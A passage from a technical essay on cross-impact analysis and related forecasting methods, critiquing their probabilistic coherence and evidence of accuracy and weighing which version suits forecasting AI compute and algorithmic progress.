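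After many runs, the program counts how often each event occurred. Schindler cites a study by Johnson that found the averages settled within about 50 runs. Fifty runs seems too few to measure small effects, because a probability near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points after 50 independent runs, compared with 1.6 points after 1,000.

### Testing judgments and policies

The analyst can now change one judgment and run the simulation again. If the results barely change, there is little point in refining that judgment. To test a policy, the analyst changes the probability of the event that the policy would affect, or adds a new event, and compares the results with those of the original run.

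Gordon gives an example about the chemical industry in which one event is greater government intervention in innovation. Setting its probability to 1 changed the other events as follows. The fourth column is the average of the two before it, calculated here for comparison:

| Event | Initial probability | Experts' answer if government intervenes | Average of the two | Gordon's simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
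| Use of plastics expands sixfold | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Computers perform much chemical research | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Industry expands into textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The simulation has roughly halved every impact because it takes the events in random order. In about half the runs, the program decides whether returns decline before it gets to government intervention, so the probability of a decline is still 0.20. In the other half, it is 0.40.

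This averaging might be reasonable if the intervention could come at any point in the forecast period. For a policy already in force at the start, it understates the effect that the experts predicted. Having the program settle the policy event before the others fixes this. Gordon and Hayward did something similar in 1968 by making the program test necessary predecessors first. An AI forecaster using the method to study an export ban on chips would also need to have the program settle the ban first.

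### The matrix breaks Bayes' rule

All twelve impacts in the four-event matrix fall within Gordon's limits. They still cannot all be conditional probabilities. There are two ways to calculate the probability that events 1 and 2 both occur, and they ought to agree:

- P(1|2) × P2 = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24
- P(2|1) × P1 = 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125

The two products must be equal by Bayes' rule. If P(1|2) is 0.60, then P(2|1) must be 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, but the matrix has 0.50. Gordon's limits miss this error because they compare each impact only with the initial probabilities, not with the impact in the opposite direction.

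The other five pairs also fail. In three of the six pairs, the two effects even go in opposite directions. For example, event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, but event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. This is impossible with conditional probabilities, because if learning that one event occurred makes the other more likely, the reverse must also be true.

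The simulation would not necessarily reveal the problem either. Gordon says that inconsistent judgments can make the simulated probabilities differ from the initial ones, but in a matrix with only events 1 and 2, they don't. If the program tests event 2 first, the probability of event 1 averages 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.017 = 0.25, its initial value. If it tests event 1 first, event 2 likewise comes out at its initial 0.40. The final probabilities match the initial ones even though the probability of both events occurring is 0.24 in the first order and 0.125 in the second. The simulation averages the two, giving about 0.18.

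Even a matrix that obeys Bayes' rule for every pair of events may be impossible as a whole. For example, three events might each have a probability of 0.50, with no two able to happen together. Every impact would then be 0, which is within the limits, and every pair would obey Bayes' rule. But the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.50.

*Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) sets out the requirements for an admissible set of probabilities. It also derives limits on the probability that several events all occur or all fail to occur, and suggests that these limits could replace the simulation. In Gordon's earlier example, the initial probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 put the chance of both events between 10% and 50%. A range like this shows how much the experts' answers leave undetermined,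 whereas a simulation uses its adjustment rule to determine the rest.

Jackson and Lawton concluded that the probability problems ruled out the then-current form of cross-impact analysis as a quantitative technique. They still recommended it for promoting discussion and thought some of its results could serve as a rough guide.

### The causal reply

Defenders of the method can answer that the experts were never giving conditional probabilities. When asked what happens to event 1 if event 2 occurs, people may think about what event 2 would *cause*. One event can make another more likely even though the second makes the first less likely. In Gordon's chemical example, a large expansion in plastics raises the probability of government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, because it increases demand for consumer protection and pollution control. Intervention lowers the probability of the expansion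 from 0.15 to 0.10. These answers violate Bayes' rule, but they make sense as a description of cause and effect.

Murray Turoff argued in 1972 that the usual probability relationships need not hold for such answers. In *Problems in futures research* (1977), Helmer offered a causal version of the method to avoid the criticisms of what he called "correlational" cross-impact analysis. Turoff and Bañuls (2011) returned to the causal interpretation, on the grounds that the events are unique and have no statistical history. The analyst infers causal relations by disturbing a participant's initial view of the future and seeing how the other estimates change.

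There is some evidence that people do hear the question this way. Schindler quotes Mitchell and Tydeman, who developed another version of the method in the late 1970s, as finding that respondents were often confused by the question and often took it to mean "if A occurred *first*, what is the probability of B?" On that reading, 0.60 and 0.50 can both be right. Let a be the probability that event 2 occurs before event 1 has done so, whether or not event 1 follows, and let b be the probability of the opposite order. Then

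- a + 0.50b = 0.40
- b + 0.60a = 0.25

The solution is a = 0.393 and b = 0.014. The answers are consistent only if event 1 almost never comes first. An expert might well reject that implication on seeing it. The implication also conflicts with the simulation, which tests event 1 before event 2 in half the runs.

The causal interpretation therefore preserves the experts' answers, but it has considerable drawbacks. The analyst can no longer check the answers against Bayes' rule or Gordon's limits, since both apply to conditional probabilities. The analyst also cannot use the formula for the effect of an event not occurring, and has to ask the experts for that effect too or make a further assumption. Schindler adds that without the rules of probability it is hard to justify one way of processing the answers over another. Turoff assumed that estimators would be consistent and let them revise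 their answers on a computer until the results met their expectations, but people can be satisfied with results that are wrong.

Mitchell and Tydeman tried to keep both interpretations. They asked explicitly time-ordered questions and calculated the conditional probabilities from the answers, so the usual consistency checks could be used again. Their full scheme has up to five questions for each pair of events, or up to 225 for ten events. Respondents can skip questions they find too difficult, but the calculation then requires an approximation.

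A forecaster has to choose how to interpret the matrix entries before asking the questions, because the same entry can't be used both to update on news about compute and to predict the effect of a compute cap, unless the correct number happens to be the same for both.

### What the initial estimates already include

The initial probabilities are also ambiguous, and Gordon describes two ways to interpret them. In the original approach, experts estimate each event's probability assuming the other events have not occurred, and the simulation then adds the impacts. In the more common approach, experts already take the other events into account, and the simulation is used mainly to check whether their estimates are consistent with each other.

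The difference can be large. Take event 1, with its initial probability of 0.25, and suppose that only event 2 can affect it. If the experts allowed for event 2, the overall probability is 0.25. If they assumed that event 2 would not occur, 0.25 is the probability of event 1 *without* event 2, and the overall probability is

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.39

If an estimate already includes the influence of event 2, this adjustment counts that influence twice. This can happen when an analyst adjusts the historical algorithmic trend for research compute, because the trend may already reflect its effect.

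The formula for the effect of non-occurrence starts from the overall probability, so it is valid only under the second interpretation. An analyst therefore cannot ask for isolated estimates and then follow the rest of Gordon's procedure unchanged. Schindler suspects that experts' actual estimates fall between the two interpretations, allowing for other events incompletely and unsystematically. If so, clearer instructions would help, but no formula could fully separate the impacts the experts had included from those they had left out.

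### Effects that involve three events

Each cross-impact question covers one pair of events. In the run above, events 2 and 3 both occurred, and the program multiplied the odds of event 1 by 4.5 and then by 0.53. Nobody had asked the experts how likely event 1 would be if both happened, so the program had to assume that the two effects could be combined by multiplying them.

A cross-impact program that multiplies odds can produce a wrong probability even when every judgment entered is correct. Suppose that an AI capability appears if and only if compute and algorithmic efficiency both pass certain levels, and that the two are independent, each with a probability of 0.50. The capability then has a probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.50 if either input passes its level. These judgments obey Bayes' rule. Each success multiplies the odds of the capability by 3, from 0.33 to 1. When both inputs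 succeed, the program calculates odds of 0.33 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 0.75, but the correct probability is 1.

This matters for AI because some proposed links between compute and algorithms are non-additive. A matrix of pairs can record that each input helps without recording that neither is enough alone. The analyst can add "both inputs pass their levels" to the list as a separate event, but must already suspect the three-way effect to do so.

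Dalkey raised a related objection, that pairwise judgments cannot determine how likely whole scenarios are. Four events, for example, can combine into 16 scenarios. Because the scenario probabilities must add to 1, only 15 of them are free to vary. The four initial probabilities and a consistent estimate for each of the six pairs supply only ten constraints, so many different sets of scenario probabilities may fit the same judgments.

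### The number of judgments

With n events, experts must judge each of the n² − n ordered pairs. Ten events require 90 judgments and forty require 1,560, which would take one expert 26 hours at a minute each. Gordon writes of matrices this size that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Including three-way effects, in which two events jointly affect a third, would add 360 questions for ten events and 29,640 for forty.

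Jackson and Lawton observed that if the answers are conditional probabilities, one half of the matrix determines the other by Bayes' rule. This halves the number of impact judgments needed, to 45 for ten events and 780 for forty. The shortcut doesn't apply under the causal interpretation, because the effect of algorithms on compute can't be derived from the effect of compute on algorithms.

The labour would be easier to justify if people judged conditional probabilities more accurately than marginal ones. Gordon described that assumption as unproved in 1994, almost three decades after he helped invent the method.

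## Versions of the method for trends rather than events

Gordon's algorithm handles events that either happen or do not, but the inputs to an AI forecast are quantities that grow. A forecaster can turn a quantity into an event by setting a threshold, such as 10^28 FLOP for the largest training run. This loses information, because largest runs of 10^26 and 9 × 10^27 FLOP then count as the same outcome. Some later versions of the method simulate the quantities themselves. Others divide each quantity into a few levels and study combinations of levels.

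### Events that bend a trend

Trend impact analysis starts from an ordinary extrapolation and adjusts the curve up or down to account for events. The Millennium Project (2024) lists it among Gordon's contributions to futures research. The method responds to the limits of forecasting from historical data alone, limits that *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* (Agami, Omran and colleagues, 2008) describes as well known.

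The analyst fits a curve to past data. Experts then list events that could move the quantity off the curve, and for each event they estimate:

- the probability that it happens in each of several periods
- how long the quantity takes to start responding, to reach its largest response and to settle
- the size of the largest response and of the settled one

Suppose training compute grows by 0.60 OOM a year, so extrapolation gives growth of 2.40 OOMs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Experts estimate a 20% chance of a major chip supply disruption at the end of 2027, a 20% chance of one at the end of 2028, and a 60% chance of none. They expect the loss of compute to peak at 0.5 OOM two years after a disruption and settle at 0.3 OOM after four. At the end of 2030, the loss would therefore be about 0.4 OOM from a 2027 disruption or 0.5 OOM from a 2028 disruption. The expected loss is 0.20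 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.18 OOM, which lowers the growth forecast to 2.22 OOMs.

Compute grows by 2.40 OOMs with 60% probability, and by 2.00 or 1.90 OOMs with 20% probability each. The mean is 2.22 OOMs, but none of the three possible futures ends there, so the analyst should simulate the events as well and report the spread.

In trend impact analysis, events affect trends but trends do not affect each other. If a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress, the experts have to estimate that effect separately. With ten events, three periods and four inputs, they need 30 probabilities and 200 figures describing how the inputs respond to the events. They also have to avoid subtracting the effects of shortages that the historical trend already reflects.

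### Trends that influence each other

Julius Kane's KSIM, published in 1972, drops the events and has the trends act on one another. As Gordon explains, Kane expressed every variable as a percentage of its maximum value. The experts give each variable a starting level and fill in a matrix of positive and negative impacts. At each time step, the program updates a variable x, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by raising it to a power:

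new x = x^p

p = (1 + Δt × total negative impact) / (1 + Δt × total positive impact)

Δt is the length of the step. Each impact is the matrix entry multiplied by the current level of the variable that exerts it, and the formula uses the absolute values of negative impacts. If the positive impacts are larger, p is below 1 and x rises; if the negative ones are larger, x falls. In either case, x stays between 0 and 1.

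For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency is at 0.30 of its maximum, research compute is at 0.40 with an impact of +2, and a data shortage is at 0.50 with an impact of −1. Compute contributes 0.80 on the positive side, and the data shortage contributes 0.50 on the negative side. With Δt = 1, p is 1.50/1.80 = 0.83, and algorithmic efficiency rises to 0.30^0.83 = 0.37.

KSIM handles feedback easily because its matrix can include effects in both directions between compute and algorithms. It also needs few judgments, at most 24 for four inputs (16 impacts, four starting levels and four maxima).

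The maxima are a serious problem for AI, since nobody knows the highest possible level of algorithmic efficiency. Raising x to the power p multiplies its logarithm by p, so with constant impacts a variable covers the same share of its remaining distance to the ceiling, in OOMs, at every step. The table shows algorithmic efficiency growing by 0.78 OOM in the first year under three assumed ceilings:

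| Ceiling above today's level | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs | 2.9 OOMs |
| 6 OOMs | 3.0 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| 12 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs | 5.9 OOMs |
| Straight extrapolation | 3.9 OOMs | 7.8 OOMs |

The ten-year forecasts with the lowest and highest ceilings differ by a factor of about 1,000. Even for investment, which world output limits, the range of ceilings in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model spans a factor of about 100.

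The scaling also distorts the impacts. A variable at a thousandth of its maximum has a thousandth of its full influence, so compute would have almost no effect on algorithms until it came close to its maximum. An analyst can avoid this by putting the logarithm of each quantity on the 0-to-1 scale, but still has to choose a maximum.

Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, objects that KSIM's variables are so abstract that clear recommendations are hard to draw from the results, and that the impacts stay fixed for the whole projection. The analyst could change the matrix from period to period, but this would require more judgments. KSIM also produces a single path for each variable, with no probabilities. Lipinski and Tydeman (1979), in *Cross-impact analysis*, extended KSIM to include events alongside trends.

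Probabilistic system dynamics also combines events and trends, but uses equations that the modeller writes for each case. System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT, represents a system as stocks, such as installed chips, and flows that increase or reduce them. A flow can depend on any stock, so the model can contain feedback. A standard model produces the same curves on every run. According to Gordon, The Futures Group, a consultancy, combined such models with a time-dependent form of cross-impact analysis, an approach that John Stover first explored in a 1975 simulation of Uruguay's economy.

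At each step, the program updates the quantities, adjusts the probabilities of the events and draws random numbers to decide which events happen. Those events then change the quantities, the equations or the probabilities of other events. Many runs give a distribution of paths.

The earlier formula for algorithmic progress, ga = s + k × gc, can serve as one of the equations. If s is 0.48, k is 0.5 and compute grows by 0.60 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 6.90 OOMs in five years in a run without disruptions. In another run, an export ban halves the growth rate of compute after two years, and the total is 5.55 OOMs. Of the 1.35 OOMs lost, 0.90 comes directly from compute and 0.45 from slower algorithmic progress. In trend impact analysis, the experts would have had to estimate the 0.45.

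However, the modeller needs a value for k, and past data do not determine it. Drawing k at random in each run at least carries this uncertainty into the forecast. The modeller's judgments can also be harder to find than in a matrix, since a reader has to look through the equations for them.

### Consistent scenarios

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances in 2001 for systems that experts understand mainly in qualitative terms. Each factor has two or more possible states, and the experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that a scenario consists of one state for every factor. It is consistent if, for each factor, no other state has a higher total score from the rest of the scenario.

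Here is a matrix for three AI factors, with scores invented for illustration. Each row shows how one state influences the other factors:

| If this is the case | Investment high / low | Compute growth fast / slow | Algorithmic progress fast / slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment high | – | +3 / −3 | +1 / −1 |
| Investment low | – | −3 / +3 | −1 / +1 |
| Compute growth fast | 0 / 0 | – | +2 / −2 |
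| Compute growth slow | 0 / 0 | – | −2 / +2 |
| Algorithmic progress fast | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | – |
| Algorithmic progress slow | −2 / +2 | +1 / −1 | – |

The −1 in the fifth row represents labs that buy fewer chips because better algorithms let them manage with less compute. To check the scenario of high investment, fast compute growth and slow algorithmic progress, the analyst adds up the three matching rows:

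- Investment: high scores −2 and low scores +2, so the chosen state, high, is inconsistent.
- Compute growth: fast scores 3 + 1 = +4 and slow scores −4, so fast is consistent.
- Algorithmic progress: fast scores 1 + 2 = +3 and slow scores −3, so the chosen state, slow, is inconsistent.

The scenario is inconsistent. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent: high investment with fast growth in both inputs, and low investment with slow growth in both. These are the two states in which the feedback loop can settle. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, and 2 of 243 combinations are consistent.

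The test does not measure how likely either scenario is. The experts never gave a probability for any state, and the scores only rank the states of each factor. Doubling every score in the table would leave the same two scenarios, as would replacing every 3 with a 2. An expert who thought the all-fast scenario nine times as likely as the all-slow one could fill in the same matrix as an expert who thought the reverse. Roponen and Salo (2023) point out in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that methods of this kind therefore cannot provide inputs for probabilistic risk analysis or expected utility calculations.

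In succession, a procedure for finding consistent scenarios, the analyst starts from any scenario, switches the inconsistent factors to their highest-scoring states and checks again. A consistent scenario's weight is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it. These weights can seem to indicate probabilities. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) proposes making a separate matrix for each period, taking the highest-weight scenario in each, and reading the resulting chain as the system's most probable path.

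The weights depend on the switching rule, though. If the analyst starts from the scenario that failed above and switches every inconsistent factor at once, the search returns to its starting point after three rounds and cycles forever. If the analyst switches only the factor with the largest gap between its chosen and best scores, the search reaches the all-fast scenario in one step. Under this second rule, each consistent scenario has a weight of 4 out of 8, which only reflects the symmetry of the matrix. Zhao recognises that symmetry can give extremely good and extremely bad scenarios equal weights, so the chain might jump between them from one period to the next. Zhao suggests adding weights by hand.

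*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) also runs cross-impact balances through several periods, with random shocks. Ross states that the share of runs reaching a scenario is not its probability. He or she regards the exercise as structured expert judgment for exploration and stress tests, and warns against treating it as a validated model of how a system changes. Using a separate matrix for each period also adds work. Four factors with three states each need 108 scores in one matrix, so three periods need 324.

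### Scenarios with probabilities

A Bayesian network gives every combination of states a probability. It consists of a diagram in which arrows connect the factors, and a table for each factor with the probability of its states given the states of the factors that point to it. If investment influences compute, and both influence algorithms, then

P(investment, compute, algorithms) = P(investment) × P(compute | investment) × P(algorithms | investment, compute)

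Suppose investment has a 60% chance of being high. If it is high, compute growth has a 70% chance of being fast, and if both happen, algorithmic progress has an 80% chance of being fast. The probability of all three is then 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 34%. The scenario with high investment, fast compute growth and slow algorithmic progress, which failed the consistency test above, has a probability of about 8%.

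The probabilities are coherent as long as each row of a table adds up to 1. The tables can also represent non-additive effects, which Gordon's program gets wrong. For example, if a capability needs both compute and algorithms, the table has a separate row for the case in which both succeed.

These rows multiply quickly. If a factor has three states and four other factors point to it, each with three states, its table has 81 rows and needs 162 numbers. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so to represent feedback the analyst has to copy each factor for every period. Compute in 2027 can then influence algorithms in 2028, which influence compute in 2029.

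In *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, Panula-Ontto argues that these features make Bayesian networks awkward when experts are the main source of information, and offers AXIOM as an alternative with similar outputs. In AXIOM, a factor is a "statement" with several "options", each with an initial probability. Experts choose from a set of functions that raise or lower a probability by varying amounts, instead of giving a new probability for every combination of options. Panula-Ontto presents this as a compromise between accuracy and ease.

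Each statement also has a timestep. The program starts with the statements that have the earliest timestep. For each one, it picks an option at random according to the current probabilities and applies that option's impacts to the other statements. An option's final probability is the share of runs in which it is picked. An analyst studying an export ban can put the ban in the earliest timestep and compare runs with and without it, which avoids the halved impacts in Gordon's chemical-industry example. In *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, Turoff and Bañuls get a rougher time order by separating initial conditions, which no other event can influence, from outcomes, which cannot influence other events. Their 18-event model of software projects needs about 196 estimates, compared with 306 impacts for a full matrix.

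Because every AXIOM run selects exactly one option per statement, the final probabilities always obey the rules of probability, but they may differ from the experts' initial probabilities. If they do, the analyst has to work out whether the experts missed indirect influences or made judgments that contradict each other.

### Fitting probabilities to conflicting judgments

Another approach is to accept that experts will contradict themselves and find the coherent probabilities closest to their estimates. SMIC, a 1974 method, does this for yes-or-no events, but Panula-Ontto notes that many solutions are possible and that the method's choice among them is somewhat arbitrary.

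Roponen and Salo apply the idea to factors with several outcomes. Their experts estimate a multiplier for two outcomes a and b:

C = P(a | b) / P(a)

If fast compute growth has a probability of 0.40, fast algorithmic progress has a probability of 0.50 and the multiplier is 1.5, the probability of both is 1.5 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.30. The multiplier is the same in both directions, so one estimate covers each pair of outcomes. This method builds on *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021), in which experts gave upper and lower bounds for the multipliers and had to keep all their statements consistent.

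Roponen and Salo remove that requirement. A computer chooses probabilities for the whole set of scenarios so as to minimise the sum, over all the judged pairs, of

(fitted probability of a and b − C × P(a) × P(b))²

while matching every marginal probability exactly.

In the earlier impossible example, three mutually exclusive events each have a probability of 0.50. The experts' multipliers are all 0, but the best fit gives each pair a probability of 0.17, or a multiplier of 0.67. The analyst can see from the gap between 0 and 0.67 that the statements conflict and by how much.

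Fitting all the scenarios at once takes too much memory for large problems, so Roponen and Salo add one factor at a time and keep the probabilities already found. In the three-event example, this fits the first pair perfectly, at 0, and leaves the other two pairs at 0.25 each, so all the error is in the pairs that include the last event added. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that early factors have more influence on the result, and advise putting factors first if later ones do not affect them.

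Roponen and Salo used the method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces. Eleven factors with three outcomes each gave 177,147 scenarios. Experts scored the impacts from −3 to +3, and the researchers converted the scores to multipliers from one third to three. They skipped pairs they considered conditionally independent. A laptop computed all the scenario probabilities in 3.9 seconds. The calculation gave a 41% chance that 3D printing would not play a major role in supplying spare parts, in peacetime or in a crisis.

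Many distributions usually fit the pairwise multipliers equally well, and Roponen and Salo's program tends to pick one close to uniform. An analyst can instead search all the best-fitting distributions for the highest and lowest probability of a given scenario, which shows how much of the answer comes from the experts. More fundamentally, the multipliers describe statistical dependence, so they cannot predict the effect of a cap on compute. The arrows in the Bayesian network that Roponen and Salo build from their results do not show causal influence either.

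### Choosing a version for AI inputs

The last column of this table counts the numbers that experts must supply for four inputs, with three levels each where a method uses levels:

| Version | Continuous growth | Feedback | Time order | Coherent probabilities | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend impact analysis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the analyst simulates the events | 230 with ten events |
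| KSIM | Up to a fixed maximum | Yes | Yes | None | Up to 24 |
| Probabilistic system dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the equations |
| Cross-impact balances | Levels only | Yes | With a matrix per period | None | 108 |
| Bayesian network | Usually levels | With copies per period | With copies per period | Yes | 20 to 80 for one period |
| AXIOM | Levels only | With statements per period | Yes | Yes | Up to 120 for one period |
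| Fitted multipliers | Levels only | No | No | Yes | Up to 66 |

Probabilistic system dynamics suits AI forecasting best because it is the only version that combines continuous growth, feedback, time order and probabilities without workarounds. Forecasters can already write growth equations for compute and algorithms, so they can reserve expert judgment for discrete events, such as export bans, and for coefficients that the data don't determine, such as k. If several events depend on one another, a small Bayesian network can supply their joint probabilities.

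KSIM is quicker to set up, but over ten years its forecasts for AI would mostly depend on the ceilings the forecaster chose. Cross-impact balances are useful earlier, for finding feedback loops among investment, compute and algorithms that the equations should include. They are a poor basis for ruling out futures, since a combination that fails the consistency test may still have a substantial probability.

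## How well cross-impact analysis and trend extrapolation have predicted

Cross-impact analysis asks far more of a forecaster than extending a curve does, and the extra judgments are worth collecting only if they improve the forecast. Four kinds of evidence could support the method:

- coherence: the results obey the rules of probability
- usefulness: the people who took part found it helpful
- reproduction of the past: the method arrives at what happened when it starts from older information
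- accuracy: forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome turned out well

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.50 to every question always scores 0.25.

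### Coherence

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate, with a lower total Brier score, however events turn out. For example, if three mutually exclusive events are each given a probability of 0.50, the total score is 0.75 whether one of them happens or none does. Lowering each probability to one third reduces the total to 0.67 if one happens and 0.33 if none does.

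The theorem guarantees an improvement on the incoherent forecast, but the improved forecast may still be poor. A forecaster who treats every event as an independent coin toss, for example, is coherent despite using no information about the world. The guarantee also doesn't extend to Gordon's simulation. Its final probabilities are coherent because the program counts complete scenarios, but they may not improve on the experts' answers.

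*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers to logically related questions tended to have better Brier scores. This may be only because better forecasters are more consistent, so it doesn't show that removing contradictions from a set of forecasts makes them accurate.

Schindler tested whether people can supply usable answers. Nine naval officers and a professor read about an invented crisis in which fighting in Baluchistan spread from Afghanistan to Iran and Pakistan and drew in the Soviet Union. Schindler kept six of the 29 events they proposed: three developments, such as Soviet and Afghan forces taking control of Baluchistan, and three American responses, such as sending a carrier task force.

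Respondents answered five questions from Mitchell and Tydeman's scheme about each of the 15 pairs of events, 75 in all. In four of the questions, they estimated how the probability of one event would change if the other had or had not already happened. In the fifth, they said which event would probably come first if both happened within 14 days. Schindler averaged the answers and calculated eight probabilities for each pair, one for every combination of what happened and in what order.

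All 15 pairs produced impossible values, below 0 or above 1. In six pairs, at least seven of the eight values were impossible, and some values exceeded 30. Schindler had expected averaging to make such problems rare. Mitchell and Tydeman's repair procedure would have set the impossible values to zero, which Schindler thought would destroy too much information. Inventing a consistent set of values would have defeated the purpose of the trial. The planned analysis therefore stopped before it produced any scenarios or compared the American responses.

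Averaging experts' probabilities can create contradictions even when each expert is coherent. Suppose one expert gives event A a probability of 0.90 and event B a probability of 0.30, and thinks B cannot happen without A. Another gives both events 0.10 and expects them to happen together or not at all. On average, they give A 0.50, B 0.20, and B given A 0.67. Multiplying 0.50 by 0.67 gives a 0.33 chance that both happen, which is higher than the chance of B alone. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the experts' probabilities that both events happen, 0.30 and 0.10, to get 0.20, then dividing by the average for A to get 0.40 for B given A.

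It is unclear how much of the trouble in the crisis exercise came from averaging. Schindler suspected that the repetitive forms, the awkward phrase "prior occurrence" and a question order that made earlier answers hard to track contributed to it. Respondents had also tended to think in chains when proposing events, with each event prompting the next, and may have found it unnatural to judge the events separately.

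Schindler then looked for another kind of order by ranking the eight values for each pair and matching each outcome with the one in which the first event had gone the other way. In seven of the 15 pairs, the partner of the top outcome ranked last, the partner of the second ranked second to last, and so on. Only about 1% of random rankings have this pattern. Schindler concluded that the respondents had reasoned consistently in these cases and that the probability format had hidden this consistency.

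I would not put much weight on that test.

 

Schindler noticed the pattern only after looking through the rankings, so treating it as chosen in advance exaggerates its significance. The 1% figure is also correct only if all rankings are equally likely, but the eight values for a pair come from the same few answers. If the formulas make two values add up to a fixed amount near zero, a value of 30 for one means the other is around −30, and a mirror image can appear regardless of what the respondents thought. Schindler ended by calling cross-impact analysis "a developmental methodology" until researchers understand what people mean by their answers.

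Language models have since made it easier to fill in a matrix. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts debated 15 factors with three states each and agreed on a score and a confidence level for each of 1,890 influences. A cross-impact balance program then generated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050. It varied the scores randomly around the agreed values, with wider variation where confidence was low, and added further shocks.

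Ross and Ross define robustness as the share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent after random changes to the matrix. This tests sensitivity to small errors. If the model's score for the effect of policy on hydrogen is badly wrong, small changes around that score will not reveal the error. More runs don't help either, because they reduce the sampling error but add no information about Germany.

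The study did not compare the simulated panel with human experts or real outcomes. For what they call "Glass Box" validation, Ross and Ross provide transcripts of more than 250,000 words, in which a reader can trace the argument behind each score and look for mistakes. But five experts played by one model probably share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different training. Ross and Ross note that different models could play the experts instead.

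The pathway they present in detail was selected by simulated stakeholders instructed to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions, so it is not a forecast. In that pathway, German climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 because of a random transition that the program drew independently of the other factors.

### Usefulness to analysts

The CIA tried cross-impact analysis in the 1970s, after its director, William Colby, asked for experiments with new methods of political analysis. *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978) describes the work of the division Heuer headed, which ran the experiments. The first cross-impact study was about Rhodesia, where a white-minority government was fighting a guerrilla war. Frank Moritz's account of the study is a chapter of *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (Heuer, 1979).

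Heuer reported that the country analysts received the technique very well and that it seemed to offer considerable promise for dealing with complex interactions. Heuer based this on the analysts' reaction and did not compare the forecasts with later events in Rhodesia.

The analysts' reaction is weak evidence about cross-impact analysis in particular. Heuer reports that analysts typically began the division's projects sceptical or hostile and ended them thinking the work was interesting and well worth doing. If analysts liked most of the methods they tried, their approval cannot show which ones predict well.

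The division designed a tougher test for another project. It adapted political scientist Ted Gurr's model of political violence and had experts estimate 18 variables for each important political group in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia. The experts updated their estimates every month for six months to test whether the model could predict changes in the potential for violence. The results were mixed, and Heuer concluded that the model needed considerable changes. Repeated forecasts over a fixed period can produce disappointing results like these, and analysts can learn from them.

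Heuer measured the division's success by its survival through a reorganisation, the circulation of its reports and, above all, its influence on how other analysts worked. These were reasonable aims for a small office in a sceptical agency, but they gave it little reason to track the accuracy of its forecasts.

Part of the difficulty was that intelligence analysts regard the events they study as unique. A single 70% forecast is hard to call right or wrong, whatever happens. But an agency that makes a hundred such forecasts on unrelated subjects can check whether about 70 of the events occur.

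### Reproducing the past

Gordon and Hayward already knew the outcome when they supplied the estimates for their Minuteman exercise. Schindler's description of the exercise includes no accuracy score.

Even a good score would have been weak evidence that the method could predict, because many different sets of the 100 numbers in a ten-event matrix would make one known decision look likely. Running the program a thousand times does not change this, because every run uses the same matrix and there is still only one real outcome to compare the results with. Gordon and Hayward recognised that ranking events by their final probabilities gave them a plausible scenario, but one no more consistent than others the program could produce.

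A fairer retrospective test would use experts who did not know the outcome, or a rule fixed in advance and applied to many cases. The first option is harder when a language model simulates the experts. Text from the 1970s onward includes accounts of how the Cold War ended, so a model trained on it could produce a "forecast" from 1968 by repeating those accounts.

### Are conditional judgments more accurate?

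The evidence on foresight methods in general is also thin. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises a report that found robust evidence for human judgment forecasting and quantitative prediction, but little evidence that foresight methods work. It treats this as a reason for caution rather than for rejecting the methods, because people in the field have shown little interest in evaluating them. This is only indirect evidence about cross-impact analysis, since foresight includes many other techniques.

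The case for cross-impact analysis depends partly on the premise that people judge conditional probabilities better than direct ones. Gordon called this premise unproved and listed whether conditional judgments are easier to make or more accurate as an open research question.

Arithmetic shows when they would help. Suppose a forecaster can either estimate the probability of A directly, with a typical error of 0.10, or estimate P(B), P(A|B) and P(A|not B) and combine them with the equation behind Gordon's limits.

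If P(B) is 0.50 and B raises the probability of A by 0.40, the combined estimate has approximately these errors:

| Errors in the three judgments | Typical error in P(A) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 each, independent | 0.08 |
| 0.15 each, independent | 0.12 |
| 0.10 each, all in the same direction | 0.14 |

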